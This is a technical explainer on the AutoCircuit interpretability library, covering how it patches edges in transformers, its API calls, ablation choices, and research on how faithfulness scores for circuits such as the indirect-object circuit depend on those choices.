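# AutoCircuit: a library for patching transformers, finding circuits and testing them

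## What AutoCircuit does and the ideas behind it

AutoCircuit is an open-source Python library for studying how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, carries out a particular task. Joseph Miller released it in 2024. It is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, research that uses a network's internal signals to work out what algorithm the network has learned. A user gives the library a model and a set of prompts, and can then replace chosen signals inside the model during a run (patching), search automatically for a small part of the model that performs the task (a circuit), and measure how well a circuit performs the task with everything else switched off.

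Researchers typically use AutoCircuit to study one behaviour of one model. For example, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used it to study how the language model GPT-Neo-125m recites its training data word for word. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model continued perfectly, built pairs of prompts from them, and scored the importance of every connection in the model. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the full model's performance, and found that it needed at most 5% of the connections. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but the reverse was not always true.

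Users can run AutoCircuit on their own prompts and on models larger than GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses. Lasy and colleagues wrote their own prompts, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the paper that accompanied the library, tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, which is more than twenty times the size of the smallest GPT-2. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a newer library, is therefore too narrow in describing AutoCircuit as a tool for a fixed set of tasks on models about the size of GPT-2. It is right about a practical burden, though, because AutoCircuit needs prompts in contrasting pairs and the user has to write both halves.

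### The transformer as a graph

A transformer works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it holds a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its place in the text. The vector passes through a series of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, while an MLP transforms the information at a single position. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, known as the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a logit, a raw score, for every possible next token.

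Because the components only ever add, their contributions stay separable. Write *x*₀ for the starting vector and *oᵢ* for the output of component *i*. Component *j* then receives

input to *j* = *x*₀ + the sum of *oᵢ* over all components *i* that come before *j*

and each earlier component has its own term in that sum. One can therefore draw the model in two ways without changing any of the arithmetic: as a single trunk from which components branch off and to which they add back, or as a network in which a direct line runs from every component to every later one. Miller and colleagues call the network of direct lines the "factorized" view, and take it from work by Elhage and colleagues (2021).

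In the factorized graph, each node is a component, here an attention head or an MLP, and each edge carries one component's output to the input of one later component. Two extra nodes represent the start and end of the residual stream. The graph allows more precise changes than the trunk because changing an edge directly affects only one receiver, whereas changing a node's output affects everything downstream. In the one-layer example in Miller's blog post *How To Do Patching Fast*, replacing the signal on the edge from an attention head to the MLP changes the MLP's input but not the head's direct contribution to the output.

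AutoCircuit names an edge by its two ends. "MLP 2->A5.2.Q" runs from the MLP of layer 2 to the query input of head 2 in layer 5, counting from zero. Each head has three inputs. The query and key together determine which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the value supplies the content. The library can treat these inputs as separate destinations, which increases the number of edges. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. With separate inputs, and the start of the stream counted as a further source, it has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into the heads, 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the final output.

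Users choose the graph when they prepare a model. Setting `factorized=True` lets them ablate individual edges; without it, they can ablate only whole nodes, according to AutoCircuit's *Patchable model* page. AutoCircuit's *2) Circuit Discovery* guide also describes an option that gives each token position its own edges. This is useful when a researcher believes that a component matters only at a certain position, such as the second name in a sentence, but it requires all prompts to have the same length.

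### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, a selection of nodes and edges, that researchers claim performs a specific, narrow task. The best-studied task is indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues (2023) traced a circuit in GPT-2 by hand. An example prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the correct next word is "Mary". To predict it, the model has to detect that one of the two names has already occurred twice and output the other.

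This is the clean prompt, which poses the task. The corrupt prompt is similar, but altered so that the right answer changes or no longer exists. Miller and colleagues use "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats here, so nothing singles out Gary or Nora as the answer. The rest of the sentence is the same, so the model's internal activations on the two prompts differ only because of which names occur and whether one repeats.

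Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output on the task. A researcher cannot simply cut the circuit out and run it, since its components still expect a full sum as input. The test instead leaves the model in one piece and ablates the circuit's complement, meaning everything in the graph that is not in the circuit. To ablate an activation is to replace it during a run in order to remove the information it carries. If *M*(*x*) is the full model's output on prompt *x*, and *C* is the circuit, Miller and colleagues write the circuit's output as

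*F*(*x*) = *M*(*x* | do(*a* = *ã*)), for every activation *a* outside *C*

Here *ã* is the replacement value, and "do" is causal inference notation for a value that the experimenter sets. The next step is to compare *F*(*x*) with *M*(*x*). In the John and Mary example, the usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If this difference is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, the circuit recovers 75% of it. A negative percentage would mean that the circuit gives "John" the higher logit. A percentage well above 100% is also a poor match, because the circuit's logit difference is then larger than that of the model it is supposed to explain.

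The heads and MLPs in AutoCircuit's circuits are parts of the model's own architecture, and a circuit describes how they handle a whole family of prompts. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents the library circuit-tracer, which finds feature circuits instead. The nodes in these circuits are features, learned units that ideally each stand for one recognisable concept. A separately trained auxiliary model extracts the features, and each graph explains how the model produced a single output.

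### What zero, mean and resample ablation remove

The definition of faithfulness leaves the replacement value *ã* open. AutoCircuit's *3) Other Features* guide lists three kinds, and they remove different things.

An activation, such as the output of one attention head at one token position, can be split into two parts. Let *c* be its average over many prompts built on the same sentence pattern. On a particular prompt *x*, the activation is then *c* + *v*(*x*), where *v*(*x*) is the difference from that average. Roughly, *c* carries what the prompts share, such as that the text is English, that the sentence has reached "for", and that a person's name should come next, while *v*(*x*) carries the names themselves.

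Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, which removes both *c* and *v*(*x*). To still perform the task, a circuit must include the components that work out that a name comes next, as well as those that choose the name. Zero ablation is the simplest method and needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary point. Later components are trained on inputs in a certain range, and nothing in that training makes a vector of zeros represent "no information". Miller and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push the model far from its usual activations, and the output may then be noisy for reasons that have little to do with the task.

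Mean ablation replaces each ablated activation with its average across prompts. This removes information about the specific names but keeps the context the prompts share, so the rest of the model can still predict that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name.

Resample ablation takes the activation from a run on the corrupt prompt, which gives *c* + *v*(corrupt). This also keeps the shared context, but it replaces John and Mary with Gary, Nora and Naomi. Resampling therefore removes the original information and adds a specific alternative. The blog version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports the effect on a second task, in which Pythia 2.8B has to name a famous athlete's sport from three possible sports. The model is right 33% of the time when every activation is mean-ablated, as expected from guessing, but 0% of the time when every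 activation is resampled. This is because the athlete in the corrupt prompt always plays a different sport, and the model answers with that one.

The choice of ablation depends partly on what the researcher wants to learn. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that context as given and wants to know how the model picks the right name. Their main finding is that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, for example with mean or resample ablation, and by nodes or by edges.

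Mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged, since they determine what counts as constant. A reader of the blog post pointed out that an average over general web text would work about as well as zero ablation, because typical web text doesn't lead up to a person's name, so the average would remove the expectation of a name along with the names themselves. Even within a single task, the choice matters. The functions on AutoCircuit's *Ablation activations* page can average over the clean prompts, the corrupt prompts or both. Every clean prompt of the John and Mary type repeats a name, so an average over clean prompts preserves the information that there was a repetition, which is much of what the circuit is supposed to detect, while an average over corrupt prompts does not. The example in the README of *AutoCircuit*, the library's code repository, uses the corrupt prompts and takes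 a separate average for each token position, which preserves information about word order.

### Origin, requirements and upkeep

Miller announced the library in *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post about the method that makes AutoCircuit fast. The method can replace the signals on any set of edges in a single run of the model. Miller credits it to Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), who used it in work on removing unwanted behaviours from a model by ablating selected connections. The paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, followed in July 2024. Miller, then at the research organisation FAR AI, wrote it with Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, and it was an oral spotlight at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) that year. The README cites it under a slightly different title, *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*.

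AutoCircuit can be installed with `pip install auto-circuit`. It runs on PyTorch and on TransformerLens, a widely used package that loads language models and exposes their internal activations. Ecosyste.ms' *auto-circuit* page, with data from about August 2025, lists Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.0.1 or later and TransformerLens 1.4.0 or later within the 1.x series. These limits may be out of date, because the release notes for version 1.0.1, reproduced on Safety CLI's *Auto-circuit* page, mention "more lenient" dependency versions without listing them.

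The latest release is version 1.0.1. DepScope's *auto-circuit* page, a package tracker, dates it to 24 August 2024 and still listed it as current in May 2026, with one maintainer. PyPI's *auto-circuit* page, the official download source, offered the same version in February 2026. Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository's last change in about mid-2025, so the repository may contain fixes that the installable package lacks. It also listed ten open issues, 76 stars and 55 downloads in a month. AutoCircuit is a small, occasionally maintained research tool, and users who run into a bug will probably have to read the source code.

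TransformerLens had reached version 3.1.0 by May 2026, according to DepScope's *transformer-lens* page. Even Seth and colleagues, whose library is two years newer than AutoCircuit, had checked theirs only against the 2.x series and listed support for version 3 as planned. For AutoCircuit, it is safer to start with Python 3.10 and a 1.x release of TransformerLens, and to try newer versions once a known example runs.

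## How AutoCircuit patches edges

Researchers can patch a node, an edge or a whole path, and the choice determines how many later components receive the replacement. Miller coined the term "edge patching" in *How To Do Patching Fast* because earlier work had used the technique without giving it its own name.

### Nodes, edges and paths

A toy model with one attention head followed by one MLP, and a single number in place of each vector, shows the difference. On the clean prompt, the stream at the last token position starts at 2 and the head adds 3. The MLP reads this sum, squares it and adds the result to the stream. On the corrupt prompt, the stream still starts at 2 because both prompts end in the same word, but the head adds only 1.

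| What the researcher replaces | MLP reads | MLP adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 25 | 2 + 3 + 25 = 30 |
| Edge from attention to MLP | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 2 + 3 + 9 = 14 |
| Edge from attention to output | 2 + 3 = 5 | 25 | 2 + 1 + 25 = 28 |
| Attention node | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 2 + 1 + 9 = 12 |

Patching both of the head's outgoing edges gives 12, the same as patching the node. In any model, patching all of a node's outgoing edges is equivalent to patching the node.

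Path patching controls a signal's whole route from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define it by rewriting the network as a tree. Wherever several components use the same output, they copy everything upstream of it, so that each user has a copy of its own. With *f* for the head and *g* for the MLP, the toy model becomes

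output = *x*₁ + *f*(*x*₂) + *g*(*x*₃ + *f*(*x*₄))

Here *x*₁ to *x*₄ are four copies of the prompt, one for each route. Putting the corrupt prompt in *x*₄ alone changes only the route through the head and then the MLP. The output is 14, the same as for the edge patch. In deeper models the two techniques can give different results, because an edge patch affects everything downstream of the edge's destination, while a path patch also specifies which later components receive the change. Testing every path would take far more computation than testing every edge, because GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths but only 11,611 edges if each head counts as having one input. AutoCircuit does not implement path patching.

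Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which traced the John and Mary circuit, "path patching" from a head to a later component includes any route through MLPs. The procedure takes four runs. The first two collect activations on the original and the altered prompt. The third changes the sending head's output, holds all other heads at their original outputs and recomputes the MLPs, which gives the receiver's new input. The fourth uses that input and measures the effect. In the toy model, this kind of path patching from the head to the output gives 12, because the MLP in between responds to the change, whereas AutoCircuit's edge patch gives 28. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still uses "path patching" for replacing the signal on a single edge. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking whether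 each paper treats MLPs as nodes or as part of the connection.

### One run for any set of edges

Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so AutoCircuit can swap any term in the sum and compute the new input without running the model again.

It begins by running the model on the prompts that supply the replacement values, such as the corrupt prompts. It stores the output of every source in one tensor, an array with several dimensions. A source is anything an edge can start from: the start of the residual stream, an attention head or an MLP. The library then runs the model on the clean prompts. As each source finishes, the library writes its output into another tensor of the same shape. Before each destination *j* runs, the library corrects its input:

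new input to *j* = input to *j* + the sum over sources *i* of *mᵢⱼ* × (*rᵢ* − *oᵢ*)

*rᵢ* is the stored replacement, *oᵢ* is the source's output in the current run and *mᵢⱼ* is the mask for the edge. The input already includes *oᵢ* as a term, so a mask of 1 replaces *oᵢ* with *rᵢ*, a mask of 0 leaves it unchanged, and values in between give a mix of the two. For the edge from attention to the MLP in the toy model, the correction gives 5 + 1 × (1 − 3) = 3, as in the table.

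The value *oᵢ* must come from the current run, not from an earlier clean one. Suppose a user patches the edges from attention to the MLP and from the MLP to the output. The MLP's stored output on the corrupt prompt is 9. In the patched run the MLP receives 3 and also produces 9, so the correction at the output is 9 − 9 = 0 and the result stays at 14. Subtracting the MLP's clean output of 25 instead would give 14 + 9 − 25 = −2, which is wrong. Because the library always subtracts the value actually in the sum, the correction is exact no matter how many upstream edges the user has patched.

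A model computes its components in order, so it has computed all of a destination's sources before the library uses them. One run can therefore patch any set of edges, and the GPU can process all of a destination's sources together. An edge can connect components in non-adjacent layers, as Miller told a reader of the post.

The correction depends on where the model applies layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. In GPT-2 each component normalises its own input without changing the running sum. The library can therefore correct the sum first and let the destination normalise the result, which treats normalisation as part of the destination. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do the same. As a result, replacing one signal can rescale all the others that the same destination reads. If a model normalised the running sum between layers, later sums would no longer contain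 *oᵢ* in its original form, and the correction would be wrong. Miller agreed with a reader about this and knew of no models built that way. However, the original 2017 transformer and BERT normalise the sum after each addition, so the method does not work on them without changes.

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) used the technique first, with the opposite mask convention, where 1 keeps an edge and 0 ablates it. Zero-ablating 12 edges of GPT-2 small lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.944 to 0.567 on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic output. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) makes the same substitution, input minus output plus corrupted output, in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer but also keeps a running sum.

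### The calls in order

After loading a model and a dataset, a user needs three calls. This example patches one edge with its value on the corrupt prompts:

```python
model = patchable_model(gpt2, factorized=True, separate_qkv=True,
                        slice_output="last_seq", device=device)

for batch in test_loader:
    replacements = src_ablations(model, batch.corrupt, AblationType.RESAMPLE)
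    with patch_mode(model, replacements, ["MLP 2->A5.2.Q"]):
        logits = model(batch.clean)
```

`patchable_model` builds the graph and prepares the model, here with individual edges and separate query, key and value inputs. The user has to set `separate_qkv` for any TransformerLens model. With `slice_output="last_seq"`, the library uses only the output at the last token position, where the model predicts the answer. According to AutoCircuit's *Graph utils* page, the call modifies the model it receives, so a user who also needs the unmodified model should load a separate copy. `device` defaults to the CPU, so GPU users have to set it.

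`src_ablations` makes the tensor of replacement values, and its `AblationType` argument selects zero, mean or resample ablation. Resample ablation takes a single batch of prompts, while an average over the dataset takes the whole data loader. The example in the *3) Other Features* guide passes a data loader for resample ablation, but the function's code in AutoCircuit would reject it. Each replacement also has to line up with its clean prompt, which is why the call above is inside the loop. `batch_src_ablations` covers a whole dataset and returns a tensor for each batch.

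A dataset average only needs to be computed once. AutoCircuit's *1) Getting Started* guide uses `TOKENWISE_MEAN_CORRUPT`, the average over corrupt prompts at each token position. It then patches six edges that together lead from the start of the residual stream through MLPs 1, 2 and 3 and head 5.2 to the end.

`patch_mode` turns patching on for the indented block. It sets the masks of the named edges to 1 and all other masks to 0, so users list the edges to replace, not the ones to keep. If an edge name is misspelt, the model runs without that patch and raises no error. A note in the code lists this as something to fix. The masks keep their values after the block ends, so a later call that names no edges will silently reuse them. Users can call `model.current_patch_masks_as_prune_scores()` to check that the number of ones in the masks equals the number of edges they meant to patch.

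### Wrappers, masks and cached prefixes

`patchable_model` places a wrapper module around each part of the network that acts as a source or destination. As AutoCircuit's *Patch wrapper* page describes, a source's wrapper writes to the shared tensor of current outputs, and a destination's wrapper corrects the input before passing it on. Most wrappers do both.

Each destination's wrapper also holds the masks for its incoming edges. For the query inputs of layer 5 in GPT-2 small, the masks form a grid of 12 heads by 66 earlier sources. If the user gives each token position its own edges, the grid gains another dimension. The masks are PyTorch parameters, like the model's weights, so PyTorch can calculate gradients with respect to them and train them. Several of the library's automatic search methods depend on this.

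AutoCircuit can also avoid repeated work when all prompts begin with the same text. For instance, every prompt in the sports task that Miller and colleagues tested opens with the statement that Tiger Woods plays golf. The keys and values that attention heads compute for this opening do not depend on what follows, so the library can compute them once. If the user sets `tail_divergence=True` when loading the dataset, AutoCircuit finds the shared opening, stores its keys and values, and removes it from the prompts. The user then passes the stored values to `patchable_model` through the `kv_caches` argument.

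This shortcut does not affect resample ablation, because the opening is identical in the clean and corrupt prompts, so its activations would not change anyway. It can affect zero ablation, because the stored keys and values keep their normal contents, whereas zero ablation of the full prompt would also erase signals within the opening.

### Speed

Miller and colleagues measured AutoCircuit's speed with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that patches a model's edges one after another and discards those that matter little. They ran ACDC on a single GPU, using both AutoCircuit and the official ACDC code, on a two-layer model with only 0.5 million parameters. The official code patches through hooks, functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network runs. The researchers repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds, since a lower threshold keeps more edges. The two programs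 count edges differently, so the researchers compared the share of edges kept.

AutoCircuit was significantly faster than the official code, whose running time depended heavily on the share of edges kept. AutoCircuit's running time did not change with that share, because it always includes the masks for all edges in the calculation.

The test is good evidence that AutoCircuit runs ACDC faster on a small model, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the patching method, because AutoCircuit's version of ACDC also stores the results of earlier layers and starts each run partway through the model when only later layers have changed. Miller expected the ratio between the two programs' running times to stay about the same on larger models. He didn't test this fully, because ACDC becomes very slow on GPT-2 when it keeps more than half of the edges.

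Even with fast patching, measuring the effect of each edge separately takes at least one run per edge. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC needed about five hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while methods that estimate the effects of all edges at once took less than ten seconds.

### Memory and the limits of edges

The method uses a lot of memory because it keeps every source's output separate. Each of the two tensors has the size

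sources × prompts in the batch × tokens per prompt × width of the residual stream

For 16 prompts of 20 tokens in 32-bit precision, each tensor takes about 154 megabytes in GPT-2 small, which has 157 sources and a width of 768. In Pythia 2.8B, which has 1,057 sources and a width of 2,560, each takes about 3.5 gigabytes. Using smaller batches or shorter prompts reduces the total, as does removing an opening that the prompts share. Other methods with a mask for every edge have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) states that edge pruning, which learns the masks by optimisation, also retains all previous activations.

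Edge patching cannot express every hypothesis about paths either. Consider a model with two heads in its first attention layer, 0.0 and 0.1, then an MLP, then heads 1.0 and 1.1. A researcher wants to patch only the path

input → head 0.0 → MLP → head 1.0 → output

Patching the edge from head 0.0 to the MLP changes too much, because head 1.1 also reads the MLP's altered output. The solution in *How To Do Patching Fast* is to run the model on the corrupt prompt and patch clean values into every edge that is not on the path. The corrupt signal can then travel only along the path, and head 1.1 receives the MLP's clean output.

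The trick works whenever each component needs only one version of its input. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, supplied an example where this condition fails. The researcher now wants to patch two paths at once:

- input → head 0.0 → MLP → head 1.0 → output
- input → head 0.1 → MLP → head 1.1 → output

Head 1.0 should receive the MLP's output with only head 0.0 corrupt, and head 1.1 should receive its output with only head 0.1 corrupt. The MLP would have to run twice, on different inputs, but in an edge-patched run it runs only once. If both routes are left open, heads 1.0 and 1.1 each receive an MLP output that mixes the two corrupt signals. That tests four paths instead of two, including the unwanted path from head 0.0 to head 1.1.

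A researcher with a hypothesis of this kind needs a tool that implements path patching, such as the framework that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released. They used it on a two-layer model to study induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. Their initial hypothesis explained 28.2% of the effect of the two heads involved, and adding more paths raised this to 73.5%. They also studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but there they patched all the paths through a given head together, which amounts to patching the node.

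## Measuring how faithful a circuit is

To measure faithfulness, a researcher specifies the circuit, ablates the rest of the model and compares the output with the full model's. Each step involves choices that can change the score.

### Running the test in AutoCircuit

`run_circuits` performs the ablation, and a metric function such as `measure_kl_div` compares the outputs. This example follows AutoCircuit's *3) Other Features* guide:

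```python
first = ["MLP 2->A5.2.Q", "MLP 1->MLP 2"]
rest = ["A5.2->Resid End", "MLP 3->A5.2.Q",
        "MLP 1->MLP 3", "Resid Start->MLP 1"]
edges = dict.fromkeys(first, 2.0) | dict.fromkeys(rest, 1.0)

scores = model.circuit_prune_scores(edge_dict=edges)
sizes = edge_counts_util(model.edges, prune_scores=scores)

outputs = run_circuits(
    model=model, prune_scores=scores, test_edge_counts=sizes,
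    dataloader=test_loader, ablation_type=AblationType.RESAMPLE,
    patch_type=patch_type)
kl = measure_kl_div(model, test_loader, outputs)
```

The dictionary `edges` gives each edge a score. `run_circuits` tests circuits of increasing size, starting with the highest-scoring edges, so here it tests the two edges with a score of 2 and then all six. A user who has a fixed circuit can give all its edges the same score.

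The guide sets `patch_type` to `PatchType.EDGE_PATCH` without explaining whether that ablates the circuit or its complement. Testing a circuit that contains every edge can show which. Its complement is empty, so if the call ablates the complement, the output should be identical to the full model's. If the output differs, the call is ablating the circuit itself and needs the other `patch_type`.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the full model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the circuit gives it *q*(*t*), then

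KL = the sum over all tokens *t* of *p*(*t*) × log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, while logit difference recovered depends on only two tokens. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 10, while the circuit gives them 9 and 5. The circuit recovers 100% of the difference, even if it gives "the" a logit of 12 and would therefore output "the". KL divergence would detect this, but it also penalises a circuit for changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

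### Six choices in the ablation

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or learned features |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
| Ablation value | Zero, mean, resample, or activations from a run with random noise added to the token embeddings |
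| Token positions | All positions, or the specific positions that the circuit names |
| Direction | Remove the clean signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupt run |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

What counts as a good result depends on both the direction and the set. Removing the clean signal from the circuit should make performance drop sharply, while removing it from the complement should have little effect. In a corrupt run, restoring the clean signal in the circuit should recover performance, while restoring it in the complement should not.

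Two of these tests compare the circuit with the full model. One ablates the complement in a clean run, and the other restores the circuit in a corrupt run. Restoring clean activations in the circuit's nodes can also send the clean signal through edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge in the complement prevents this, so it is the stricter test of a circuit made of edges.

Each of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used a different combination. The study of indirect object identification mean-ablated attention heads outside the circuit at specific token positions. The ACDC study resampled edges at all positions. A study of factual recall restored clean activations in whole layers of a corrupt run. Even the two most similar studies, on predicting a later year and on athletes' sports, differed in whether they distinguished token positions. The studies' scores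 are therefore not directly comparable.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had specified the circuit as a set of edges, but they tested it by mean-ablating the nodes outside it, with a separate average for each token position. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the score rose to nearly 150%, which is further from the target of 100%.

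The two tests differ because ablating nodes leaves every connection between two circuit heads active, including connections outside the circuit. For example, the circuit has no edges from the "previous token heads", which pass on information about the preceding token, to the "name mover heads", which output the answer. The node test leaves these edges active. The 87% therefore applies to a larger circuit than the one in the original diagram.

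Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered the score.

The order of the names also mattered. Half of the sentence patterns follow the order ABBA ("Mary and John … John … Mary") and half BABA ("John and Mary … John … Mary"), where A is the correct answer. The circuit systematically scored higher on BABA prompts, which a single average over both orders hides.

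The score also rose steadily with the number of corrupt prompts in the mean. Averaging about four prompts reproduced the original 87%. In the blog version of the paper, the researchers suggest that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a larger average only removes information. If they are right, part of the 13-point shortfall came from a noisy average rather than missing parts of the circuit.

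Scores for individual prompts varied far more than the averages did. Some were above 10,000%, and few were close to 100%. A circuit with an ordinary output can score this high when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit recovers 15,000%. The circuit has still failed to reproduce the model's near-tie between the two names, but the percentage exaggerates the failure.

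### Why the order of averaging matters

Researchers can average logit difference recovered in two ways. Wang and colleagues first averaged the differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. The following example has two prompts:

| | Full model's difference | Circuit's difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
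| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, while the average of the ratios is 137.5%. The ratio of the averages gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a large difference, while the average of the ratios gives every prompt the same weight. On the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the average of the ratios.

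A reviewer of the original study had raised this issue and was told that the two methods were equivalent because averaging is linear. This reply was wrong because division is not linear.

The ratio of averages gives a perfect score in the example even though the circuit does not match the model on either prompt. The average of ratios weights both prompts equally, but a single prompt with a near-zero difference can dominate it. Plotting the circuit's difference against the full model's for every prompt avoids both problems.

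Papers also disagree on what counts as 0%. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's difference by the full model's. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, first subtracted the difference that remains when every edge is ablated:

recovery = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the fully ablated model's is −1, the simple ratio is 75% but this formula gives 80%. The two formulas can differ greatly under resample ablation, because the fully ablated model may score a wrong answer above the correct one.

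### The docstring and sports circuits

The docstring circuit is part of a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. The task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. In the original study, the correct name received the highest logit 58% of the time with the circuit and 56% with the full model.

That result came from a test of nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, mean ablation gave a much higher score than resample ablation. The score fell sharply when they restricted the circuit to the token positions it specifies, which suggests that its heads also matter at other positions. The paper describes the original test inconsistently, as restoring clean activations in the circuit in its table of earlier studies, but as ablating everything outside it in the appendix.

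Changing only the ablation value changed the result for the sports circuit. With resample ablation of the complement, the circuit's accuracy at predicting the correct sport was 0%, the same as the fully ablated model's, while mean ablation gave a much higher score. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both values, which supports the study's narrower claim.

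Miller and colleagues describe the original sports test in two conflicting ways. The paper's table lists resample ablation, but the blog version describes mean ablation, so it is unclear which of their results to compare with the original score.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not have one optimal circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. The circuit does not have to compute anything the ablation leaves in place, such as the expectation that a name comes next. The next section covers their experiments on tiny compiled models, which test this conclusion where the correct algorithm is known.

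A commenter on the blog version replied that a clear enough question determines which ablation is correct. For example, someone asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Miller agreed and said this was the point of the phrase "the ablation determines the task".

They disagreed more about mean ablation, which the commenter considered useful only as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller answered that the two take the same compute, and that a single resample biases the model towards a particular corrupt output. The commenter then explained that their ideal was to run the model with many different resamples and average the outputs. On this view, mean ablation and a single resample both approximate that average.

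The distinction matters because a network is not linear. If an MLP squares its input, and the corrupt signal is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, mean ablation feeds the MLP the average, 2, and it outputs 4. Averaging the outputs over resamples instead gives (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. A user can approximate the commenter's ideal by pairing each clean prompt with several corrupt ones, though this requires extra runs.

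The thesis explains only some of the sensitivity. Zero and mean ablation measure different things about the model, as do tests of nodes and edges. But averaging over four prompts is meant to measure the same thing as averaging over 100. The size of the averaging dataset is a source of measurement error, which a larger sample can reduce.

### What later work adds

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) supports the warning about variation between prompts. When every edge of GPT-2 small was patched separately on each indirect-object prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. The patching was exact, so errors from a faster approximation cannot explain the variation. However, the result is about single edges, not the score of a whole circuit.

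They also tested how much the choice of prompts affects which circuit a search finds. For three models and three tasks, they bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then repeated the search on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the edges that appeared in either. The circuit's output differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts.

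The choice of replacement value affected the results in some tests. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the answer must be a later year than the one given, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 19% of prompts with an overall mean, 20% with resampling and 41% with a separate mean for each token position. Each replacement value also produced a different circuit, so these figures combine its effect on the search with its effect on the score.

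Senthil Kumar found more extreme cases with the method in *Circuit Condensation*, which trains a small add-on to a model so that fewer edges can carry a behaviour. The method uses resample ablation throughout. When Senthil Kumar switched to mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when a similar share of edges was ablated, and those that withstood the change generally kept most of the graph. This suggests that small circuits are the most sensitive to the change, because testing them replaces more of the model.

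Senthil Kumar also suggests that recoveries may exceed 100% because parts of the model outside the circuit favour the wrong answer, so ablating them increases the right answer's lead. This could partly explain the 150% recovery for the indirect-object circuit, but the study did not examine that result.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) at first seems to contradict all this. It compares zero and mean ablation on five models and six tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 in the main setting, and the paper's conclusions held under both.

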